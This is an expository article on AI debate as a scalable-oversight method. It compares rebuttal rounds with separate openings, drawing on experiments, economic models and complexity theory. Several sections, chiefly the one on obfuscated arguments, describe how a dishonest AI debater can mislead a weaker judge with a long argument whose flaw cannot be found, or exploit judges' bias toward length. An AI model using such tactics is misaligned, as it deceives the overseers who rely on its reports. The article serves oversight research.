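# Rebuttal rounds in AI debate: does answering the opponent help the judge more than separate opening statements?

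## What a rebuttal round is and what it is compared with

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for different answers to a question in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model. The judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Only the debater whose answer the judge picks gets the reward, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game as a training method for questions whose answers people cannot check unaided.

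Present training methods rely heavily on ratings: a person or a model scores outputs, and the system learns to produce ones that score well. If the rater can't tell sound outputs from those that only look sound, both can score well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Even an expert would struggle to check all of it, and the task has no crisp test of success, so some human judgement is needed. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In debate, a second model as able as the first searches for flaws, and the judge only has to decide whether a particular objection holds. Irving and colleagues wrote that for this to work, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as something to test in each setting.

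"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard only this would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Bob is right, a judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would do worse than one who heard no objections. Replies should be what makes debate useful, but a reply can also mislead the judge until someone answers it.

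To test this, experimenters need a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters. One way is to hide a passage from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only what the debaters wrote and short verified quotations. Other researchers show the judge everything and rely on a gap in ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the tasks were programming problems and grid puzzles. Each extra speech can give the judge new evidence when the passage is hidden, but only reasoning or a pointer to where to look when the judge can already see the whole problem.

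### Who has read what before speaking

Debate experiments differ in what each speaker has read before writing. Four designs cover most of them.

| Design | What the speaker has read | What the judge ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated openings | The question and the speaker's own answer | Two cases that never meet |
| Answer, then critique | The critic has read the other side's answer, which its author wrote without seeing any criticism | One answer and one assessment of it |
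| Mutual rebuttal | Each side has read the other's opening | Two openings and two replies |
| Reply to the reply | A side has read the opponent's attack on its case | A case, an attack and a defence |

A debate can combine separate openings with a rebuttal round. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had each model write an opening without seeing the opponent's, then a second speech after seeing both openings. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) chose three rounds so that a debater could criticise the opponent in round two and defend itself in round three.

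The defence comes sooner in proposer-critic debate, where one model, the proposer, gives an answer, a critic assesses it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions: Alice's answer alone (A), the answer with Bob's critique (AB), and the same exchange with a rebuttal from Alice (ABA). The research group Arcadia Alignment used the same three versions in 2026. ABA is less than a full rebuttal round because it adds a reply from Alice but none from Bob.

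The order of turns also affects when debaters can reply to each other. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simultaneous turns, in which both sides write each round having seen only earlier rounds, from sequential turns, in which the second speaker also sees the first speaker's speech from the same round. Simultaneous debaters therefore cannot answer each other until round two, whereas even a one-round sequential debate contains a reply. Michael and colleagues had debaters write their openings without seeing each other's, then take turns for every later speech.

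"Opening-only" therefore means different things in different studies. When Kenton and colleagues in 2024 cut a simultaneous debate from three rounds to one, the judge saw two separate cases and no reply. Elasky and colleagues' "openings-only" debate still gave the judge one reply, because the critic read the proposer's answer before taking a stance. Their cut removed only the later speeches. If judges do just as well after each cut, the two-sided experiment suggests that they could manage without any reply, while the proposer-critic experiment suggests only that one reply was enough.

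### The alien ship

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran a rebuttal round in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid freelance writers to attack arguments that other people had written about short stories. Each writer saw the opening arguments for both answers to a question and wrote against one of them. The researchers told the writers to respond to that argument rather than just make a new case for the other side, and paid them a bonus for each judge who chose their side.

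In one story, an alien ship is carrying off a group of humans, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct option is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters. The incorrect option differs mainly in who receives them, naming bounty hunters who are after the passengers.

In the opening statement for the correct option, the debater argues that the machine's only purpose is to hand over the humans undamaged. The debater quotes three passages, in which the machine worries that its masters will be displeased, admits that dead passengers would defeat its purpose, and agrees to return to the Moon once Kane threatens to kill everyone. The debater adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In the other opening, the debater for the incorrect option argues that the machine speaks of "masters" in the plural, and that people who want captives unharmed are probably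 bounty hunters. This debater quotes the line about displeased masters and a character repeating it, so the two quotations are really one piece of evidence.

In the counter-argument against the correct option, the writer calls that option's opening deceptive because it leaves out the masters' ill intent. This identifies a flaw, and the writer supports it with two new quotations, one of which compares the humans to "rabbits in a snare". The rest repeats the claim that the masters are "likely bounty hunters" without answering the objection that no bounty hunter appears in the story. The new quotations also don't help distinguish the two options, since any masters who wanted humans might set a trap for them.

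The counter-argument against the incorrect option also begins by repeating an earlier point, that there are no bounty hunters. The next point is that nobody in the story calls the passengers captives, but this fits poorly with a quotation that follows about the aliens keeping them. The main contribution is another new quotation, in which the ship says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." This is the first evidence of the masters' motive, which differs from a bounty hunter's.

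That line is the most useful thing in the exchange, and the first writer could have quoted it in the opening. A judge who changed sides after reading it would have benefited from new evidence, whether or not it came in a rebuttal. But someone who had never seen the bounty-hunter theory would have had less reason to look for the masters' motives. One transcript is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Raters who read the counter-arguments from four stories judged that 90% of those for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the opening. Even so, the counter-arguments did not make human judges more accurate.

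### Three comparisons

Researchers have three main ways of finding out what a rebuttal contributes.

The simplest comparison is to cut the later rounds and see whether the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Those rounds contain replies, but also more words, sometimes new quotations, and a second chance for each debater to argue its own case. A drop in accuracy would therefore show that something in them had helped the judge, but not which part. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is easier to interpret, though helpful replies and harmful extra length could still cancel each other out.

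A sharper comparison keeps the number of speeches the same but hides each advocate's speeches from the other. It grew out of consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced, in which one expert argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The expert has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and in the original version the judge can ask questions. In a later variant, open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues built double consultancy, where the judge reads two speeches for each answer in a single transcript, as in their debates, but neither advocate sees the other's case. The gap between debate and double consultancy should reflect the effect of seeing and answering the opponent's case, but it also includes an effect of training, because their consultants had trained to persuade a judge with no opponent present while their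 debaters had trained against opponents.

The label can also be misleading. In the double consultancy of Elasky and colleagues, two consultants each generate and defend an answer, possibly the same one, and the judge rules on each separately. They ran it to test whether a second one-sided case, with the extra computation it requires, could replace a critic.

The remaining method is to match length. Khan and colleagues found that debaters became more persuasive to an AI judge as the target length of their arguments rose from 100 words to 300, and that AI judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. They therefore capped transcripts at 900 words, with 150 words for each debater's speech and 300 for each consultant's. Michael and colleagues likewise doubled the consultant's allowance, to 1,500 characters a turn, of which 500 could be quotation. These limits equalise length between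 debate and consultancy, but not between debates with and without replies, because at 150 words a speech the judge reads 300 words in one round and 900 in three. Arcadia Alignment instead gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest transcript with critique and rebuttal, which equalises the computation but not the amount of argument the judge reads.

Evidence is harder to hold fixed than length. Parrish and colleagues controlled for it well by including a condition in which judges saw the quotations from each round without the surrounding arguments. This control is useful in any hidden-passage task, because most of the help judges get may come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments gave more help to the debater on the wrong side.

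Adding a speech can also change who speaks last. The critic speaks last in an AB exchange and the proposer does in ABA, so a difference in results could come from the rebuttal's content or its position. Sequential turns have a similar problem because the second speaker can answer the first speaker's final speech, but nobody can answer the second speaker's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous turns for this reason in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, citing earlier evidence that judges can favour the second speaker.

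### Scoring the judge

Most of the older studies report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. This measure works well when two debaters defend one right answer and one wrong one in random order, because a judge who guesses will score 50%. For consultancy, researchers get the same baseline by averaging over runs in which the consultant defends the right answer and runs in which it defends the wrong one.

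Proposer-critic debate has no such balance. The models that Elasky and colleagues used as proposers could solve between 60% and 74% of the tasks by themselves, so a judge who approved every answer would look moderately competent. Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers and 80 are correct. A judge who approves all 100 is right 80 times, and so is a judge who approves 65 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

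| Measure | Judge who approves everything | Judge who discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 on correct answers | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 on wrong answers | 0 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.49 |

These judges have the same accuracy, but a model trained on the first judge's verdicts would be rewarded for every mistake. F1 is the harmonic mean of two proportions. For wrong answers, these are the share of the judge's rejections that were deserved (15 of 30 for the discriminating judge) and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected (15 of 20). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong ones, so the rarer kind counts as much as the more common one. Elasky and colleagues preferred macro-F1 because the mix of right and wrong answers varied between their settings, and because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree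 with the proposer.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts that carry no information about the truth. Write TP for correct answers approved, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers approved and FN for correct answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The discriminating judge scores (65 × 15 − 5 × 15) / √(70 × 80 × 20 × 30), or about 0.49. For the judge who approves everything, the formula gives 0/0, which is treated as 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC in 2026 because it uses all four counts and detects when a judge has become too lenient or too harsh.

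Some researchers doubt that judge accuracy is the right thing to measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) rejects it as a measure of alignment and scores the advantage a model gains by telling the truth. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29. Arcadia Alignment instead measures how often the proposer's answers are correct when it has selected them to persuade the judge.

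## Economic models of opposing advocates

These scores measure how well particular judges do. Economists have instead asked how well the best possible judge could do under each format when self-interested advocates have the information. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how much the judge can hear and what the advocates can prove.

### Two reports out of five

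*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) makes the clearest case for replies. In one example, two television channels have fixed schedules for the five weekdays, and a respected expert has written a report on each day, naming the better channel. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue for channels A and B respectively. Both have read all five reports. The judge has read none and wants the channel that is better on at least three days. The formal model uses five numbered "aspects" instead of weekdays.

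Debaters can present only reports that favour their own side, and they can't misquote them. The judge has time for two reports in total. With time for three, the judge could ask Alice for three favourable reports, and Bob would have nothing to add. Each of the five reports favours one channel or the other, so there are 32 possible states. For each format, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the decision rule that picks the wrong channel in the fewest states, counting a state as half a mistake if the wrong channel wins half the time.

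Suppose first that only Alice speaks and presents two reports. A judge who accepts any two reports will be wrong in all ten states where exactly two days favour her. The best rule is to accept two reports only if both come from Monday to Wednesday or both from Thursday and Friday. If three days favour Alice, at least two of them must fall in the same group, so she never loses a case she should win. She wins wrongly in only four states, where the two days that favour her are Monday and Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday.

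If both debaters present one report at the same time, as in isolated openings, the minimum number of mistakes rises to five. One rule that achieves this minimum treats the week as a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and lets Bob win if his day is next to Alice's. Suppose only Monday and Tuesday favour Alice. Bob needs Friday if she presents Monday, and Wednesday if she presents Tuesday. He has both reports but must guess which to use, so he loses half the time. This happens in ten states, which gives an average of five mistakes.

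When Alice presents a report and Bob answers it with one of his own, the minimum is three. Glazer and Rubinstein give this rule:

| Alice presents | Bob wins if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If all 32 states are equally likely, the judge is right 90.6% of the time with a reply, 87.5% with one speaker and 84.4% with simultaneous speakers. Here are the verdicts in seven of the states:

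| Days that favour Alice | Who should win | Alice alone | Both at once | Bob answers Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon, Tue, Thu | Alice | Right | Coin toss | Right |
| Tue, Wed, Fri | Alice | Right | Coin toss | Right |
| Mon, Wed | Bob | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Thu, Fri | Bob | Wrong | Coin toss | Right |
| Mon, Tue | Bob | Wrong | Coin toss | Wrong |
| Wed, Thu | Bob | Right | Coin toss | Wrong |
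| Mon, Wed, Fri | Alice | Right | Coin toss | Wrong |

When Monday, Tuesday and Thursday favour Alice, she wins by opening with Monday, because Bob's only winning answer would be Tuesday and he can't present a day that favours her. When only Monday and Wednesday favour her, Bob wins because he can answer Monday with Tuesday and Wednesday with Thursday. The rule picks the wrong winner only in the last three rows. When only Monday and Tuesday favour Alice, she opens with Monday and Bob again has no winning answer, although the other three days favour him. When Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour Alice, she has the majority, but Bob wins because he can answer every opening.

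No rule for this format can make fewer than three mistakes. Alice wins whenever she has some day and all the days that would answer it, and since she has five possible openings, there are at most five such winning sets. A winning set of one day would cause five mistakes by itself. A set of two days causes one mistake, in the state where she has only those two, and gives her the win in three of the ten states where she has exactly three days. A set of three days causes no mistake but gives her the win in only one of those ten. With no two-day sets, the judge therefore misses at least five deserved wins. With one, the judge misses at least three deserved wins and grants at least one false win. With two, the judge misses at least one and grants at least two false wins. Three or more two-day sets produce at least three false wins.

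The improvement from five mistakes to three also depends on the judge changing the rule. If Bob could see Alice's report but the judge kept the rule about neighbouring days, Bob would no longer have to guess. Alice would then lose in all five states where she has three days that are not in a row, and the total would still be five mistakes.

### Why the same reply can win or lose

Although all five reports carry equal weight, under the best sequential rule Bob can answer Monday's report with Tuesday's but not with Wednesday's. The judge can learn from what Bob leaves out. Bob would have answered with Tuesday's report if he could, so when he presents Wednesday's instead, the judge can infer that Tuesday's favours Alice. Alice then has two known reports to Bob's one, and she has the majority unless Thursday's and Friday's both favour Bob. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that this gives her a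 75% chance of being right.

If Bob does answer with Tuesday, the chance that Alice has the majority is only 20%. She would have opened with a day he couldn't answer if she had one, so only five states are possible, and she has the majority in just one of them (Monday, Wednesday and Friday).

As a result, Alice wins if she opens with Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, but she also wins if she opens with Wednesday and he answers with Monday. This is odd because most people would expect the relative strength of two reports not to depend on which is presented first. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair. Five days form ten pairs, and the winning answers in an optimal rule can cover at most eight of them.

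Their small surveys suggest that people judge a reply by the argument it answers. When 58 students at Tel Aviv University chose between Wednesday's and Thursday's reports as an answer to Tuesday's, about 69% preferred Wednesday's. Another question concerned a debate over whether education had improved in most capital cities, in which an opponent had cited a decline in Bangkok. Half of 38 students chose Manila as the best counterexample, ahead of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels seems to admit that Manila would not have helped. However, the students were choosing a persuasive reply, so the surveys don't show that listeners reach better decisions by interpreting replies this way.

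A judge who takes the reports at face value gets no benefit from the reply. One report for each side is a tie, so the judge must toss a coin in every state except the two where all five reports agree. The expected number of mistakes is 15, whether or not Bob has seen Alice's report.

Glazer and Rubinstein also accept that nobody uses rules like their table. They expect people to use rules that can be put into ordinary words, such as answering a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city and any other city with one from outside the region. That rule leads to seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to name two cities from the same group leads to only four. If the judge is limited to simple rules, adding an opponent could therefore make the verdicts worse, even though the opponent speaks second and knows all the facts.

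### When advocates can show everything

The argument for replies largely disappears once the judge has time for all the evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between advocates brings out all the relevant facts when those facts can be verified. They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated judge may not need competition. Such a judge would treat Alice's silence about Wednesday as an admission that Wednesday favours Bob. If the judge is less sophisticated or less informed, competition isn't generally enough, because both advocates may want to hide the same fact, but it can be enough when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

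With the five reports, Alice presents every report that favours her, Bob presents the rest, and the judge counts them. Neither advocate needs to know what the other presented. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a more general version of Milgrom and Roberts's condition, in which at least one advocate must want the judge to know the true state, whatever that state is.

Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, asked whether further rounds of counterargument help when nothing limits what an advocate can show. In their model, the advocates begin with no more information than the judge. Each advocate sees the earlier advocates' designs before designing an investigation, which can be as detailed as they like. The judge sees the results whatever they are. Li and Norman give the example of the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which each side's economist analysed the same data and released rebuttals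 to the other's reports.

They found that extra turns add almost nothing. If three advocates speak in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, the judge's possible final beliefs can be the same as with the order 1, 3, 2, because anything an advocate could show early, they can also show in their final speech. But an additional opening turn can matter, because the first speaker can choose between several possible final beliefs. This advantage disappears when there are only two possible states of the world.

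Li and Norman also found that sequential speeches can be less informative than simultaneous ones. An advocate may want to reveal a little more but hold back because a later speaker would respond by revealing something worse. Simultaneous speakers don't face that threat. This result covers only equilibria in which advocates don't randomise, and it requires that they can coordinate their investigations in any way they like. Li and Norman give examples where, without those conditions, speaking in turn is more informative.

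This drawback doesn't arise when two debaters care only about winning and can reveal everything. Li and Norman prove that all the facts come out, whatever the order of speaking, if there is always an advocate who would prefer the full truth to the judge's present uncertainty. Two such debaters meet this condition. If an unsure judge is about to choose Alice's answer, Bob would rather have the truth come out, because he then has some chance of winning instead of none. Replies would therefore neither help nor harm the judge. Li and Norman suggest unequal information and limits on what a single argument can convey as possible reasons why courts and debates have rebuttals. Glazer and Rubinstein assume such limits.

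Partly aligned experts are harder to analyse. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) preferred simultaneous reports because they permit full disclosure, which sequential reports generally don't. But an expert may disclose everything only because the other expert is doing so, which makes holding back pointless. In *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2019) showed that when there are several equilibria, the one the decision maker likes best is eliminated if experts repeatedly rule out strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The advantage of simultaneous reports may therefore depend on experts settling on an equilibrium they have little reason to choose.

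### Claims that an opponent can refute

In the models so far, no advocate can make a false claim. AI debaters can, which gives a reply a more obvious purpose. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a variant in which Alice names three days that she says favour her, without presenting any reports. Bob wins if he can produce a report showing that one of those days favours him. If only Monday and Wednesday favour Alice, she must name a false day, and Bob can expose it. If Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour her, the state in which she lost under the earlier rule, she names those days and Bob cannot refute her. The judge never makes a mistake and has to read only one report.

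This works only if Bob sees the list before he answers. Suppose he must choose his report at the same time as Alice chooses her list, and only Monday and Tuesday favour her. She names those two and picks one of the other three days at random. Bob has a different report to disprove each of her three possible picks, but he has only a one-in-three chance of presenting the right one, so Alice wins wrongly two times in three.

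In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) developed this idea for informed speakers who take turns and can prove only some of what they claim. They looked for rules that lead the judge to the full truth even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. When the judge knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, surprisingly little needs to be provable. Glazer and Rubinstein summarise the result as a rule that the judge can believe a speaker unless someone refutes the claim. This rule is much easier to follow than the weekday table, and doesn't require the judge to work out why Bob chose one report and not another.

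Even when experts can't prove anything, replies can help some of them inform a decision maker. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), two biased experts speak in turn, and a single round never reveals the full truth. If their biases are opposite, consulting both is always better than consulting one, and adding a rebuttal can bring out the full truth. Simultaneous reports work best in other models of advice, such as Ming Li's *Advice from Multiple Experts*, in which each expert's bias is private. In Li's model, sequential advice ranks second, and an arrangement in which the second expert can block the first one's message ranks third.

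Krishna and Morgan's result doesn't carry over to debaters who care only about winning. The experts in their model want a decision that follows the facts but is shifted somewhat in their own direction, so what they want to say depends on what is true. Alice wants channel A to win whatever the reports contain. If she and Bob could claim anything and the judge could check nothing, they would have the same options and goals whatever the truth was, so the verdict could not depend on it, however many rounds they had.

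### Which assumptions carry the result

The benefit of a reply therefore depends mainly on the judge being unable to take in all the evidence and the opponent being able to prove at least some claims false. Hidden-passage debates come fairly close to meeting both conditions, since space is limited and a verified quotation can disprove a claim. When the judge can see the whole problem, they may instead lack the time or ability to reason about it, a limit that complexity theorists treat separately.

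Glazer and Rubinstein initially assume that the judge announces a rule and keeps to it, but they show that the best rule is also an equilibrium, so a judge who was free to change the verdict would have no reason to, given how Alice and Bob behave. However, other equilibria exist. In one that they call particularly natural, Alice presents the earliest day that favours her, Bob presents the next later day that favours him, and the judge infers what she can about the days they skipped. Alice then wins whenever Monday favours her, and the judge makes seven mistakes. To avoid such outcomes without commitment, all three need to expect the same good rule for interpreting replies.

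The models in which the judge learns from a missing reply also depend on the debaters knowing the facts. Suppose that only Monday's and Wednesday's reports favour Alice, but Bob has overlooked Tuesday's, which favours him. Alice opens with Monday, and Bob answers with Thursday, the first favourable report he knows of. A judge using the best sequential rule will infer that Bob could not present Tuesday or Wednesday because both favour Alice. The judge therefore counts three days for Alice and becomes certain of the wrong answer.

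## What complexity theory says about replies

In the economic models, the judge has too little time to hear all the evidence. Complexity theorists study a judge who may see the whole problem but has too little time to work out the answer. They ask which questions such a judge can settle under each format when both debaters play perfectly.

To answer this, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a procedure that runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 1,000 symbols long, a million steps might be acceptable, but a search through 2^1000 possibilities would not. The debaters have unlimited computing power. A complexity class is the set of yes-or-no questions that a given setup can settle. Below, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no".

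### From one case to many replies

A judge with no help can settle the questions in the class P. For questions in the next class, NP, the judge also hears one argument from Alice, with no opponent. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, but if Alice names 300 people, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs.

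Now suppose the judge wants to know whether the largest group of mutual friends has an even number of members. Alice's case alone isn't enough, because she could present a group of 312 and leave out one of 313. But if Alice and Bob each submit a group without seeing the other's, the judge can go by the larger one. If the largest group has 312 members, Alice wins by submitting it, whatever Bob submits, and if it has 313, Bob wins in the same way.

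The class S₂P consists of the questions that separate opening statements can settle. Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced it in the 1990s. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) describes it as a contest in which the side that is right always has an irrefutable certificate, which wins regardless of what the other side submits. Irving and colleagues' holiday debate would also fit this format if the judge could reliably rank any two destinations. Each debater's best move would then be to name the best destination, so neither would need to hear the other first.

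A reply helps when the right objection depends on what the other side has proposed. Suppose the question is whether a city can station its ambulances so that they can reach every district within ten minutes, whichever ten roads close. Alice proposes a placement, and Bob names ten roads. If the true answer is no, every placement fails for some set of ten closures, but that set may differ from one placement to another. Bob can find the right ten roads once he has seen Alice's placement. Without seeing it, he would need ten roads whose closure defeats every placement, and there may be no such ten. He would have to guess, like the debater in the weekday example who had to guess which report to present.

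To write the difference in symbols, let H(q, y, z) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice's speech y and Bob's speech z, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge receives | Class | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | P | H(q) = 1 | H(q) = 0 |
| One case from Alice | NP | ∃y H(q, y) = 1 | ∀y H(q, y) = 0 |
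| Isolated openings | S₂P | ∃y ∀z H(q, y, z) = 1 | ∃z ∀y H(q, y, z) = 0 |
| Alice's case, then Bob's reply | Σ₂P | ∃y ∀z H(q, y, z) = 1 | ∀y ∃z H(q, y, z) = 0 |

The last two rows differ only when the answer is no. Bob then needs a single argument that beats everything Alice could have written if the openings are isolated, but he only has to answer what she actually wrote if he can reply.

Σ₂P is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further alternating speech moves the debate up one level. If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. The debaters can play the game out, and the judge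 only has to check the moves and count the score.

### What has been proved

Each of these formats can settle every question that the ones before it can. Nobody has proved that any of them can settle more, so there is no proof that a reply lets the judge settle more questions than a second isolated opening does. Even P and PSPACE could turn out to be the same. If P equals NP, the judge could work out alone whatever a debate with any fixed number of speeches could settle.

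Theorists generally conjecture that the levels are different. Two results suggest that isolated openings are weaker than a reply. Cai showed in 2007 that a judge who could toss coins and get instant answers to NP questions could decide every problem in S₂P without debaters. And if isolated openings could decide every problem in Σ₂P, they could also decide every problem that any fixed number of alternating speeches can, which most theorists think unlikely.

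AI systems proved several related results in autumn 2026 without settling whether P equals NP. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving a standard NP problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, which is faster than that but still far slower than polynomial time. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. After that proof, the theorist Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96% (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). On 3 December, Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

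Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches, by asking random questions of one untrusted expert with no opponent. However, the proof requires a full mathematical description of what the judge is checking, and nobody can write one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem is false when the procedure includes calls to a black box, such as a person whose answers nobody can derive from a formula. Debate still works in that setting, which is the main theoretical argument for having an opponent.

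Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They show that one expert is enough if a small share of wrong human answers would not change the conclusion, because the judge can then spot-check a few of the answers.

Keeping the debaters apart can also help. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) records that if the judge can toss coins and question each debater separately, the class of problems the judge can settle becomes EXP, everything a computer can settle in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is provably larger than P. So in theory, hearing the opponent isn't always an advantage, although this judge asks many rounds of questions rather than just reading two finished cases.

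### Narrowing a dispute to one receipt

According to Irving and colleagues, long debates are powerful because each reply discards most of the dispute. Suppose Alice claims that eight receipts add up to £102, when they add up to £92, and the judge has time to look at only one. Alice must split her total into two parts, Bob picks the part he disputes, and she splits that part again.

| Alice's claim | Her two parts | True amounts | Bob disputes |
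|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts 1–8: £102 | 1–4: £50; 5–8: £52 | £50; £42 | 5–8 |
| Receipts 5–8: £52 | 5–6: £35; 7–8: £17 | £25; £17 | 5–6 |
| Receipts 5–6: £35 | 5: £17; 6: £18 | £17; £8 | 6 |

The judge looks at receipt 6, sees £8 and rules for Bob. Alice's two parts must add up to the claim she is defending, so if the claim is false, at least one of the parts is too, however she splits the total. If her total had been right, she could have given true figures throughout, and any receipt Bob chose would have matched her figure. A million receipts would take only 20 splits.

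Separate opening statements could lead the judge to the same verdict here. If Alice and Bob each wrote out every subtotal, the judge could start from the two totals and follow the subtotals on which they disagreed down to a receipt they had reported differently. Replies only save the debaters from writing out roughly a million subtotals each.

Replies matter more when the full case is too long for anyone to write. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2^n. With n = 300, there are more numbers to check than atoms in the observable universe. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in each half, and Bob picks a half. They repeat this, and after 300 splits they are arguing about whether one number is prime, which the judge can check quickly.

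### When nobody can find the flaw

In these examples, Bob knows which part is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which he doesn't. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't find out which in a reasonable time with any published method. He has to guess, and Alice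 splits the half he picks in the same way. After about 1,000 splits, he has almost no chance of having picked the false claim every time. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can do this without being more capable than Bob.

The problem remains whichever debater wins when Bob can't find a flaw. If Alice wins, the judge rewards any false argument whose flaw is hard enough to find, and if Bob wins, Alice loses even with sound arguments when they are long.

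In this example, Bob would do better to ignore Alice's argument and make his own case. The quick test produces a short calculation that the judge could check, with a result that no prime number would give. But the rules of this kind of debate only let Bob choose which of Alice's claims to dispute. A separate opening could therefore succeed where a rebuttal fails. A separate opening wouldn't help if Bob couldn't show the judge his reason for thinking Alice wrong, such as an intuition acquired in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation arose spontaneously in Barnes's earlier experiments, so the problem isn't only theoretical.

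Barnes and Christiano had already proposed a remedy for a simpler kind of evasion, in which a debater uses a vague term and decides what it meant after hearing the objection. In cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy hasn't heard the objection, so it can't adjust its answer to avoid it. This in effect commits the debater to one complete argument, even if the argument is exponentially long. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length.

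*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a related form of cross-examination to calculate how much the judge must read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. Bob needs only this one reply, however long Alice's opening is. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. That comes to log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation with s steps, or about 33 bits for a billion steps.

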